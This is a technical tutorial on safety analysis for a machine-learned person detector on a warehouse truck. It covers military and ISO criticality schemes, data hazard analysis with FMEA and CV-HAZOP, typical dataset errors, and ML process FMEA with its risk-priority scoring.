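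The truck's network is at level A1, but its parts can fall into different classes. The software libraries that do the arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. For a Class II model, the developers have to work out an "appropriate set of requirements" from existing standards and further methods, but no such set exists for Class III. The choice between the two classes depends on the developers' own evidence that their methods are good enough, and they have an interest in a Class II result.

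Neither axis of the scheme measures severity. A network that could scratch a pallet and one that could crush a worker can both be rated A1 and Class II, so engineers still have to take the required risk reduction from a standard such as IEC 61508. The scheme also assumes that, at every level except D, learning ends before use. The delivery robots in the Navy's hypothetical example have a timing function that keeps learning while they walk and whose failure can be catastrophic, so it fits none of the scheme's levels.

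### Why the ratings leave out the likelihood of an error

The analysts assume that the network fails to detect people in the aisle, so none of the three ratings includes the probability of that failure. Exposure in ISO 26262 is only the share of time in which people are in the aisle.

Analysts rate the hazard before developers build the function, because the rating determines how carefully the developers have to build it. If the analysts lowered the rating because they expected a reliable network, the developers would do less of the work that is supposed to make it reliable.

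The other reason is that nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often software fails. Engineers know roughly how often a type of connector comes loose because thousands of machines use it. But most software serves one application, and the Department of Defense considers its failure probability "difficult at best" to determine. Software errors are also systematic, so how often they occur depends on the software's surroundings as much as on the software itself. The military's software safety handbook, quoted in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018), therefore has engineers set the probability of a software error to 1 unless they can justify a lower value.

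A trained network has an error rate measured on its test set. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, accept that analysts can sometimes use this rate as a probability, but warn that even a slight change in the operating domain can alter it significantly. Suppose the truck's network misses 0.1% of standing workers and 30% of kneeling ones. If 1% of the workers it meets are kneeling, it misses about 0.4% overall. In a warehouse where 10% are kneeling, it misses about 3.1%, nearly eight times the rate.

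Leaving out the likelihood is therefore defensible, but it gives a network that misses one worker in ten the same index as a network that misses one in a million, and the developers of both have to complete the same tasks. The Department of Defense warns that the matrix resembles a risk matrix but does not assess risk. A warehouse operator cannot use the index to choose between two trucks, or to decide whether the risk that remains after all the tasks is tolerable.

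### The analysis that a network cannot undergo

Nagy and colleagues found a gap at the top of the military scale. If a function's failure could be catastrophic and the function is in category 1 or 2, the index is 1 and the developers have to analyse the code. The usual technique is modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, three tests are enough for the rule "brake if the scanner reports an obstacle or somebody presses the emergency button", with neither condition true, only the first true, and only the second true.

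The truck's network has no conditions of this kind for detecting a worker. The program that runs the network might well pass such a test, but it would equally pass with the random parameters from before training. Testing every possible input would take so much computing time that it is almost impossible even for small systems. Nagy and colleagues conclude that developers probably cannot complete the full set of tasks for such a function.

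MIL-STD-882E still allows a component to be used when its index 1 tasks are unfinished. Analysts record the unfinished tasks as a high risk, and the programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal acceptance of the risk, with which the users' representative must concur. If nobody knows how to do the work, formal acceptance is the only option left. A thoroughly tested network and a barely tested one can therefore both be recorded as high risk.

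A programme can ask for approval to use a tailored scheme instead. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a later proposal by Nagy with 14 tasks for AI functions, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task consists of questions that help developers judge the function's safety and reliability, and the confidence they need determines which tasks apply. The tasks give developers concrete steps to follow, but it is an open question whether networks that have gone through all 14 fail less often.

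### Reducing the network's control

In their original paper, Nagy and colleagues propose taking control away from the AI function. They want developers to document whether a person or a conventional device could check its output, and to aim for category 3. For a catastrophic hazard, that category lowers the index to 2, so the code analysis is no longer necessary.

A single check usually isn't enough for this. Suppose the truck gets a laser scanner that can stop it by a fixed rule. The network then moves from category 1 to category 2, but the table gives index 1 for both. Category 3 requires redundant, independent safeguards. Smith suggests checking the category with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into combinations of causes. He assumes that the software always fails, that each hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000 times, and that an operator makes a mistake once in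 1,000 times. With the scanner alone, the probability of an accident is

1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴,

which is in his range for category 2. A second independent device, such as a radar, lowers it to 10⁻⁸, the boundary between categories 2 and 3. His own examples show that the number cannot settle the matter, since he assigns one design with two safeguards to category 2 and another to category 3, and both come out at 10⁻⁸. The calculation is still a useful check on developers who claim category 3 with only one safeguard.

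Index 2 also leaves part of the gap open, because developers still have to analyse the design. Nagy and colleagues list as an open question what a design analysis means when even the developer only partly understands how the network works. The better argument for their approach is that the scanner stops the truck when the network misses a worker, regardless of the index.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three arrangements from a draft of TR 5469. A conventional back-up can take over when a detector finds an unsafe condition. A supervisor can keep the AI's actions within safe limits. Where neither is possible, several learned components can vote on the output. Only the first two fit the recommendation for a conventional check, because in the third, trained models still make the decision. Smith concedes that extra safeguards may not be feasible and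 that some functions can only be autonomous.

A human supervisor is a safeguard only where there is time to stop the truck. If a supervisor watching the truck's camera picture needs 1.5 s to notice a worker and press the stop button, the truck travels 3 m in that time and another 2 m before the brakes take hold. It would therefore hit a worker who steps out from behind a rack 4 m ahead at full speed. In the open aisle, where the worker is 13 m away, the truck would stop 7 m short of her.

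Even the 1.5 s assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) cites a large literature in which human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They misunderstand which mode the system is in, come to depend on it, tire of alarms and of watching, and lose their skills for lack of practice. The paper describes these problems as manageable, but a supervisor whose truck needs help twice a year gets little practice.

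Analysts can already use the control categories to reject a supervisor who is too slow, because category 2 requires enough time for someone or something to intervene. The standard's note on safety displays has this condition backwards. It assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs, which taken literally means that the operator never has time to spare. The three FHA recommendations by Nagy and colleagues do not include a check of reaction time. Analysts who adopt them should also record the time available and the time needed for each situation before they count a person as a safeguard.

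### The "AI Type" score

Analysts also need to decide which functions should get this special treatment, but developers disagree on what counts as AI. Nagy and colleagues avoid this disagreement by scoring each function on how its algorithm was developed. A function gets one point if developers build it from approximated data, such as simulations or artificial images, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics, and one point if the data are only a sample of the actual population. A function with at least one point is an "AI Type".

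The truck's network qualifies because its 100,000 images are a sample of all the scenes the truck could encounter. Using artificial images would add a second point. The score doesn't depend on what a supplier calls the product, so a learned component sold as a "smart filter" would still qualify. Asking about the population also leads to a useful discussion of which scenes are missing from the sample.

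However, the score also flags much ordinary engineering. A fixed rule that stops the truck when the scanner reports an object within 3 m gets a point if the engineers found that distance by measuring 20 trucks, because they used a sample. A battery gauge that relies on a curve fitted to laboratory measurements also gets a point. Nagy and colleagues accept this consequence, since they call a regression line the most basic machine learning algorithm and ask why anyone would use one if all the points were known.

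These functions share a weakness with neural networks, because 20 measurements on dry concrete reveal little about a wet floor. But an engineer can plot 20 points, look at the line and add a safety margin, which she cannot do with millions of parameters. The score does not distinguish between these cases, but the technology classes of TR 5469 do, since a simple fitted line could well be Class I. So it makes sense to use the score as a first filter and the class to decide how much further work a function needs.

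The filter also misses some AI components. Kroll and Berzins count expert systems as AI, but these score zero if their rules do not come from data. Expert systems combine hand-written facts and rules, often in ways their programmers did not foresee. A network trained on every entry of a finite table also does not meet the sampling criterion, although it can still get some entries wrong. A function that scores zero should still be discussed if its behaviour is hard to predict.

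### Which rules demand the analysis

As of October 2026, most rules written specifically for AI components are drafts, voluntary documents or laws that do not apply yet. Manufacturers have to analyse these components mainly because a general rule covers the whole product.

In American defence projects, the obligation comes from the contract. If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming individual tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. These include the software ratings described above, but not the separate task for an FHA. The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1. According to Green, MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI in October 2023, and a January 2021 draft of its successor, 882F, had an unfinished AI criticality matrix and index. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a technical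 group identified 62 gaps in the standard. At that point the standard could still be cancelled, and 882F depended on a recommendation and a further approval.

For industry in general, the main project is TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the first part, which contains the requirements, in May 2024, and DIN started the corresponding German project in February 2025. Engineers are to use it alongside the functional safety standards for their field. BSI, the British standards body, says it applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Until it appears, engineers can use TR 5469, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and ISO 26262 from 2018, and committees were working on third editions of both in 2025. Carmakers can meanwhile use ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary unless a customer or an authority requires it.

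In aviation, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard for AI, ARP6983/ED-324. Egawa and Mariani listed it as an ongoing project in 2022 under its earlier number, AS6983, and it was still a draft in 2025. In November 2025, the European aviation regulator, EASA, published proposals on AI trustworthiness for consultation, which are not binding until the agency adopts them. In an earlier concept paper, EASA already expected applicants to carry out a safety assessment of systems with machine-learned parts.

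A manufacturer who sells the warehouse truck in the European Union already has to assess its risks under the Machinery Directive of 2006, whether or not the truck contains a neural network. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will then also have to consider hazards from foreseeable changes in a machine's "self-evolving behaviour", and an outside body will have to assess safety components that show such behaviour through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network whose parameters no longer change after training.

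The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including those on machinery, and the product needs an outside assessment. The definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, even if they have no safety function, so a route planner could qualify. The provider of a high-risk system has to identify, evaluate and reduce the risks throughout the system's life. The Act's duties for such components do not apply yet.

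## Finding hazards in the training data

The analysts now know how serious it is if the truck's network misses a person, but they still have to find out why it might. With a trained model, they usually start with the data, which take the place of a written specification. At two seconds per image, one person could look through all 100,000 training images in about 56 hours and find some of the wrong labels, but not the images that are missing from the set.

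### Why counting images is not enough

Developers often check a dataset by listing attributes such as lighting, distance and clothing, and comparing the number of images for each with the number they planned. Carter, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, object that such counts do not reflect the safety concerns behind the attributes.

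Suppose the truck's dataset has no images from the charging station and none of crouching workers. Both gaps appear as a zero in the developers' table, which doesn't show which one is more dangerous. The truck stands still at the charger, so missing a person there causes no harm. If it misses a crouching worker in the aisle, it hits them at 2 m/s. Developers with money for one more day of recording should therefore spend it in the aisle.

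A table of image counts can also look complete when it isn't. Suppose it shows 2,000 images of crouching workers and 30,000 images of dim aisles, but the photographer staged all the crouching scenes in a bright loading bay. The network then has no example of a person crouching in a dim aisle. Counting every combination doesn't solve this, because ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. Someone has to decide which combinations matter, which requires knowing what the network would do without examples of them and whether anyone would get hurt.

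### Data hazard analysis

Carter and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Army's aviation and missile centre, propose a separate hazard analysis for the data and suggest failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as one way to do it. In an ordinary FMEA, engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and how that failure would affect the next level up. In a data FMEA, the parts are attributes such as a person's posture, features such as the outline of a body, sources such as a particular warehouse or simulator, and signals such as the camera's image stream.

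The analysis has three main inputs:

- the system-level hazard assessment, including the FHA, from which the analysts learn which failures would hurt people
- the data requirements, which describe what the dataset is supposed to contain
- the plan for data sources, which explains which data the developers need and why

For the truck, a data FMEA could contain these rows, one for each of the three failures in the FHA:

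| Source and attribute | Error in the data | Expected effect on the network | Effect on people | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse recordings, posture | Nobody crouches or lies down | It misses such people | The truck hits a worker at 2 m/s | Stage and record the missing scenes |
| Annotation, partly hidden people | Annotators draw a box only once the whole body is visible | It reports a worker behind a rack too late | With a delay of 0.8 s, the truck hits her at about 1.5 m/s | Change the labelling rule and relabel |
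| Warehouse recordings, floor | All floors are dry | It reports reflections on a wet floor as people | The truck brakes hard and cartons fall on a worker beside it | Record wet floors |

If a gap remains, the developers can fill it with synthetic images or place a requirement on another part of the system, such as a laser scanner. Carter and colleagues want developers to document gaps they cannot close and report them to the certification authority. They would also like to add the probability of each error where data exist.

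They place the analysis before developers identify and collect data, so that the results can guide the collection. This is sensible, since going back to twenty warehouses for one missing posture is expensive. But this order conflicts with their list of inputs, which includes a plan that already identifies the data sources. In practice the analysts would have to do the analysis twice, first with only the FHA and the data requirements, and again once they know which warehouses and cameras the images will come from.

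After collecting the data, developers still need statistical checks to confirm that the dataset meets the requirements set in the hazard analysis. Carter and colleagues treat these checks as a complement to that analysis. They present the whole method as a proposal for discussion and do not report a trial, so it is unclear whether a data FMEA finds gaps that an experienced data team would miss.

### CV-HAZOP, a checklist for images

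The example table in the proposal comes from CV-HAZOP, a public list of things that make images hard for a computer to interpret. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues produced the list at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and describe how they did so in *CV-HAZOP*. According to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts worked on the list for a year.

The team treated seeing as a flow of information, some of which can be lost on the way. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and bounces off one or more objects. It then reaches an observer, which consists of a lens and a sensor, and an algorithm interprets the image. The team divided this chain into seven locations, with separate ones for single objects, groups of objects, and the optical and electronic halves of the observer. They described the locations with 52 parameters,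 such as the intensity of a light source or the texture of an object.

They then applied 17 guide words to each parameter. Seven are the standard ones, including "no", "more" and "part of", and the rest concern space and time, such as "close" or "faster". Some examples show how this works along the chain:

- "More" applied to the intensity of a light source gives a light that is stronger than expected, which overexposes the objects it falls on.
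- "Less" applied to the medium gives a medium that is thinner than expected.
- "No" applied to the texture of an object gives a uniform surface on which an algorithm cannot find matching points.
- "Less" applied to the exposure of the observer gives an image that is too dark to show details.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Several experts worked through them separately and then compared results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the team ended up with 947 entries.

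Carter and colleagues give a total of 1,469. *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the list, also has 1,469 numbered lines, but the number of distinct hazards is smaller because one meaning often takes up several lines, some lines only refer to others, and a few contain only the word "MISSING".

Line 319 reads as follows in full, with the abbreviations written out:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
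| Location | Object |
| Guide word | As well as |
| Parameter | Size |
| Meaning | The object is both larger and smaller than expected |
| Consequence | The object has an unusual ratio of length, width and height |
| Risk | False negative: no object reported |

Line 346 covers objects in an unusual orientation, which the algorithm may not recognise correctly. The line does not mention people, but a worker lying on the floor fits it, since she is much wider and lower than a standing worker. Other lines also apply once someone translates them to the truck's surroundings. An object that reflects no light can be mistaken for a shadow, as could a worker in black clothes. A texture that resembles the outline of another object, such as a life-size figure printed on a carton, can cause a false alarm.

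This translation is also the weak point, because different analysts can read the same generic entry in considerably different ways, as Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) concede in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. They propose a specialised checklist for each task. The team first decides which entries are relevant, then agrees on one precise description of what an image must show to satisfy each entry, and removes duplicates. Zendel and colleagues recommend revising the checklist after its first use, because misunderstandings only become apparent then.

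None of the seven locations covers the people who label the images. The list helps analysts find missing scenes, but they need other prompts to find wrong labels.

### Testing the checklist on real datasets

The original *CV-HAZOP* paper includes a test on stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by matching points between the images of two cameras. Six computer vision experts went through the 947 entries. They found 552 irrelevant to the task, could not decide on 106 from the images alone, and kept 289. They then searched three public datasets for examples of these 289 hazards:

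| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI covers the most hazards, but only a third more than the newer Middlebury set, even though it has more than eight times as many images. This supports the objection to counting images. All three sets often lacked effects of several light sources, of the medium and of the sensor.

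The experts also outlined the areas where they had found hazards, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm's match was off by more than two pixels. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was higher inside the outlined areas than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 (about 1.6 on average). Boxes of the same size placed at random had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the areas does not explain the difference.

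The results for KITTI were erratic because its reference distances come from a laser scanner, which also has trouble with reflective and very dark surfaces. Reference distances exist for about 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined areas, so the data are sparsest where the algorithms do worst. On KITTI and other datasets with similar gaps, a test that skips pixels without a reference makes the algorithms look better than they are.

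Zendel and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2017 with a specialised checklist, five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that images with hazards tended to be more difficult. A small selection of challenging images also gave an overall result comparable to that of the full datasets. The institute later built the WildDash dataset around the list. According to Naver Labs Europe, developers can use WildDash to measure an algorithm's robustness to individual hazards.

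Experts with the checklist can thus predict where an algorithm will perform poorly. However, the researchers were testing their own checklist. They also changed the areas they evaluated, not the training data, so the tests do not measure what happens when a hazard is missing from that data.

### Kinds of data error

A missing scene is only one of several things that can be wrong with a dataset. The typical errors have different effects on the network's output:

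| Data error | Example from the truck's dataset | Typical output error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | No images of people lying on the floor | The network misses them |
| Imbalance | 200 images of crouching workers among 100,000 | It misses crouching workers more often than standing ones |
| Wrong label | Annotators draw no box around crouching workers | It treats them as part of the background |
| Duplicate or leaked sample | Frames from one recording are in both the training and the test set | None directly, but the test result is too good |
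| Unrealistic synthetic image | Computer-generated workers have sharper outlines than real ones | It detects generated workers and misses real ones |
| Outdated data | The images show orange vests, but the staff now wear grey jackets | It detects workers late or not at all |
| Tampering | Somebody removes the boxes from all workers with a certain logo on their jackets | It misses people with that logo |

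ISO/PAS 8800 instead starts from the properties that a safe dataset should have. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025), a review also from Qualcomm, lists nine of these, including completeness, correctness, independence, integrity and temporality, and discusses completeness and independence in detail. For example, a dataset is incomplete if it has few images of obstacles close to the car, or no images taken at night for a car that is supposed to drive at night.

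Several of these errors can make the network miss the same worker, but they need different remedies. If the dataset has no crouching workers, the developers should record some. If it has many but the annotators didn't draw boxes around them, recording more under the same labelling rule makes the problem worse, because the new images also train the network to treat crouching people as background. The quickest way to tell the two cases apart is to search the training images for crouching people and check whether they are labelled.

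#### Wrong labels

The share of wrong labels in a dataset is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose 200 of 100,000 images show a crouching worker, and the annotators miss the worker in 100 of them but make no other mistakes. Then 99.9% of the images have correct labels. If the same 100 mistakes were spread at random over the dataset, they would affect an average of only 0.2 images of crouching workers and would barely harm the network's performance.

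A random check is unlikely to find the concentrated errors. A reviewer who checks 500 images picked at random has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of finding no errors. If she uses the FHA to choose what to check and looks at 20 of the crouching images, she can expect to find ten errors.

Many developers now have a model produce the labels and people review them. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 33–36% in manual work, with accuracy nearly identical to that of manual labels. They also note that reviewing is slow because the model's mistakes are unpredictable. A labelling model that is accurate on average can still fail on particular cases. If it has trouble detecting crouching people, it leaves them without boxes, and the truck's network learns to miss them too.

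#### Leaked samples

A leak between the training and test sets hides other errors, though it does not make the network itself worse. Suppose the developers record workers while driving towards them for 5 seconds, which gives 50 nearly identical frames per approach. They then assign each frame at random to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). The chance that all 50 frames of an approach end up in the training set is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Almost every worker in the training set therefore also appears in the test set, and the network can pass the test by recognising jackets it saw in training.

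Splitting by recording helps but may not be enough. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reports work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets used to test methods for drawing road maps from sensor data. Their training and test sets were often recorded in the same places. When researchers split the data so that no place occurred in both sets, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best turned out to be misleading. For the truck, this means keeping at least one whole warehouse out of the training data.

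#### Synthetic, outdated and manipulated data

Synthetic images are attractive for the scenes that a hazard analysis identifies, because they can show a person lying in front of a moving truck without endangering anyone. The review mentions Adver-City, a dataset that researchers made by recreating dangerous road layouts from accident reports in a driving simulator and adding glare and heavy fog. But if the truck's developers also test the network on generated images, they will not notice that it has learned to look for outlines that are sharper than in reality. They can fill gaps in the training set with synthetic images but should still test on real ones.

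Training data become outdated as the warehouse changes, even if nobody edits them, so analysts need a prompt to ask about those changes. Chambers (2025), in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggests "drift" as an additional HAZOP guide word for AI systems. Applied to clothing, it would lead the analysts to ask how long the orange vests will stay in use.

Tampering is harder to find through testing, because a manipulated network can behave normally for everyone who isn't wearing the logo. Carter and colleagues warn that even imperceptible changes to data can cause unexpected behaviour. They make protection against corruption part of configuration management, which means controlling and recording who changes what.

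### Repeating the analysis as the dataset takes shape

Abbaspour and colleagues follow the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, in which developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, implement it by collecting and labelling data, and then verify, validate and maintain it. They call for a safety analysis in each of the first three phases, with its findings added to the dataset's requirements.

The truck's analysts could use different established methods in each of these phases. HAZOP is the natural choice while they write the requirements, because it needs only a description of the operating conditions. If they apply the guide word "less" to a person's height, for example, they will think of workers who are sitting, crouching or lying down.

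A fault tree is useful during design, when the developers decide where the training and test sets will come from. A gap in the training set reaches the warehouse only if the test set also fails to expose it. If both sets come from the same recordings, any scene missing from the training set is also missing from the test set, so the test set is not an independent safeguard against that gap.

An FMEA suits the implementation phase, which consists of steps that can each go wrong. For example, the camera operator may record only during the day shift, the selection software may discard dark images as faulty, and a file conversion may shift all the bounding boxes by ten pixels.

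Some errors arise even when every step works as planned. For example, a manager may release the dataset on schedule because nobody has told her that relabelling is unfinished. Analysts use STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to find such unsafe decisions and the missing information behind them.

### The truck's missing workers

Assume that 1 in 500 of the people the truck encounters is crouching or lying down. The network misses half of them throughout the approach, in all 50 frames, and detects everybody else. It therefore misses

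1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1,000

of all people and detects 99.9%. If the developers have set 99.9% as the pass mark, the network passes.

A test set of 10,000 encounters would contain about 20 with a person crouching or lying down, and the network would miss about 10 of them. These misses are already in the test results, but only someone who evaluates the 20 encounters separately will notice the high miss rate. At a miss rate of one half, the chance that the network detects the person in all of ten such encounters is about 1 in 1,000.

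A data hazard analysis would have given the developers a reason to evaluate unusual postures separately. The FHA contains the row "missed person", and lines 319 and 346 of CV-HAZOP cover unusual proportions and orientations, which for people means posture. Unusual postures are expected to make the network miss a person, and nothing else on the truck detects people. The data requirements therefore have to include posture, with its own pass mark.

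The analysts still have to decide how many encounters to ask for. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than 1% of people who crouch or lie down. If the true rate were 1%, the network would get through n independent encounters without a miss with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This has to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

They need 299 encounters without a single miss. The 20 in the original test set would not have been enough even if the network had detected all of them, because that result would only have ruled out miss rates above about 14%. To find 299 by chance, the developers would have to record about 150,000 encounters, so they have to stage them. The requirement could read:

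> The test set shall contain at least 299 separate approaches to people who crouch, kneel or lie in the truck's path. Each approach shall start 13 m from the person, and together the approaches shall cover the lighting and clothing found in the warehouse. No person or place in the test set shall also appear in the training set. The network passes only if, in every approach, it detects the person before the truck is 3 m away.

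Without the word "separate", a developer could reach 299 frames with six approaches to the same colleague. Similarly, if the approaches are staged by having ten colleagues lie down 30 times each in the same three aisles, they are not independent, and the real confidence is lower than 95%. Adding people and places helps more than adding repetitions.

The training set needs these postures too, but the calculation does not give the number of images required. The developers can estimate it by training the network with none, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images of people crouching or lying down, and comparing the misses on a separate set of staged approaches, so that the test set stays untouched. They should train each version several times, because the random starting parameters also affect the result. They also have to retest the network on standing workers each time.

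How often the original gap would lead to a collision depends on how many people the truck meets, and needs a separate calculation. Until somebody does that calculation, the 1% limit is only an assumption. Recording the 299 test approaches with the camera on a hand-pushed cart would take about ten hours, at two minutes per approach.

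## Errors from training, model design and hardware

The truck's network may fail to detect people even if its dataset is complete and correctly labelled. The developers can train it badly or damage it when they move it to the truck's computer. Later, a faulty memory chip can change one of its parameters, or a loose cable can garble its images. Analysts can use a method from car factories for the mistakes made during development.

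### Training as a production process

In a process FMEA, engineers work out how each step of a production line could go wrong, for example because somebody set the wrong current on a welding machine. TR 5469 suggests the same kind of analysis for machine learning but gives little guidance on how to do it. In April 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland published a worked-out version in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. The paper treats the model as the product of eleven steps. The developers request data, collect them, bring them together in one place, check them and preprocess them. They then train the model, tune its settings, analyse its performance, deploy it on the target computer, validate it and analyse the feedback from its use.

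For each step, the authors list possible failures and known countermeasures. Some of their entries for three of the steps are:

| Step | Possible failure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the model | One standard cleaning procedure |
| Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automated tools that prepare the input |
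| Train model | The model overfits | Cross-validation |
| Train model | The developers choose an unsuitable algorithm | Automated search for better settings |
| Deploy model | The target computer is too weak | Automated release process |
| Deploy model | The developers cannot undo a bad update | A function that restores the previous version |

In cross-validation, developers divide their images into, say, five parts and train the network five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. If the results differ widely, the network depends too much on which images it was trained on.

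Some countermeasures in the list fit badly with the causes they are paired with. For example, searching for better settings does not help much if the algorithm is unsuitable. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a public presentation from June 2025, the speakers gave better advice for this row. They recommended clarifying the problem, documenting the data's characteristics, and comparing two or three candidate models under the same conditions. Teams should therefore use the list to prompt discussion and replace any countermeasure that does not address its cause.

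The speakers also said that the method is based on the idea that a good process leads to a good model. This is only partly true, because a network can be bad at detecting kneeling people even if nobody made a mistake. The speakers accepted that the method does not replace a hazard analysis of the whole system. The 2025 paper contains no scored example and leaves a trial to later work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to automated vehicles and a humanoid robot. It also adds a step for producing the correct answers or rewards used in training, and a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

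### Scoring a row

The team scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A severity of 10 means the failure can endanger somebody without warning. A high occurrence score means the cause arises often, and a high detection score means the team would probably not notice the problem before release. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.

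Suppose the program on the truck's computer swaps the red and blue values of every pixel. Orange vests then look blue to the network, which misses more of the people wearing them. The row could look like this, with assumed scores:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Step | Deploy model |
| Failure | The network receives images with red and blue swapped |
| Cause | The camera software on the truck stores colours in a different order from the training software |
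| Effect | The truck does not brake for a worker in an orange vest |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6, because the two programs come from different suppliers |
| Detection | 7, because a technician only checks that the network produces some output |
| RPN | 10 × 6 × 7 = 420 |

Torc takes the severity from the FMEA of the whole system, so the data scientists don't choose it. For this row, it follows from the missed person in the FHA. As a countermeasure, the developers could record 1,000 raw camera images, run them through both the training software and the truck's software, and block the release if the outputs differ. This would lower the detection score to 2 and the RPN to 10 × 6 × 2 = 120.

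### The problem with multiplying scores

Now suppose the training software often loses the time stamps in its log files and nobody notices. This annoys the developers but doesn't affect the network. With a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 10, the row also gets an RPN of 2 × 6 × 10 = 120. A team that prioritizes by RPN would treat this nuisance as just as urgent as a failure that can kill someone.

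The standard objection is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures but do not measure the distances between them. A severity of 10 isn't five times as bad as a severity of 2. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that multiplication is not defined on such scales. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiation treatment report that itself uses a process FMEA, adds that a team cannot justify averaging its members' scores either.

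The distortion can be large. On the older occurrence scale, a score of 10 stood for a failure in at least half of all cases and a score of 1 for at most one in 1.5 million, according to Quality Digest (2020). Going from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the RPN by ten, while the probability rises at least 750,000-fold. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) describes scenarios whose scores have the same product but whose risks differ by a factor of almost 1,000. Adding scores, as the car industry's HARA does, has a somewhat better basis because its scales are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

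*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* also questions whether a risk is smaller just because somebody can detect it. This objection is weaker for a process FMEA, because no truck will drive with a colour-swapped network if the comparison test blocks its release.

The car industry has long known about these problems. Its American trade body, the Automotive Industry Action Group, suggested in its FMEA manual (AIAG, 2008) that engineers not use the RPN as their primary measure of risk. In 2019, the group and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with tables of "action priority", as AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes. SAE International (2021) has since added these tables to its own FMEA standard, J1739.

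The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. If the result is "high", the team must either make an improvement or give a strong written justification for not making one. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) uses the same two combinations of scores as the truck's rows. The potentially deadly combination is rated high and the nuisance low.

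The new tables do not necessarily save work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the tables with a rule that requires action at an RPN of 100 or more. Teams that acted on every high and medium rating would have as many actions to complete as under the RPN rule. They would have fewer only if they ignored the medium ratings.

The swapped colours are still rated high even after the developers add an almost certain way of catching them. Quality Digest describes the same effect with a change that keeps a drill press from starting when a part sits crookedly, which prevents bad parts but leaves the rating high. The developers can easily prevent the colour swap by using one shared conversion program on both computers. But nobody knows how to prevent every gap in what a network learns, so many rows about training will usually end with the written justification. Reviewers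 should read it at least as carefully as the scores.

### Loss function and decision threshold

A few decisions made during training and tuning deserve their own rows, because they can make the network miss people even when every program works correctly. One is the choice of the loss function. Suppose that a dark shape at the foot of a rack turns out to be a person in 30% of the training images that contain one. If the loss counts a miss and a false alarm alike, the network does best to report nobody, since it is then right 70% of the time. If p is the probability of a person, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm, reporting a person is the better choice when

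p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, which means p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the limit is 50%. If a miss counts 20 times as much, the limit falls to 1/21, or about 5%, and the network should report the dark shape.

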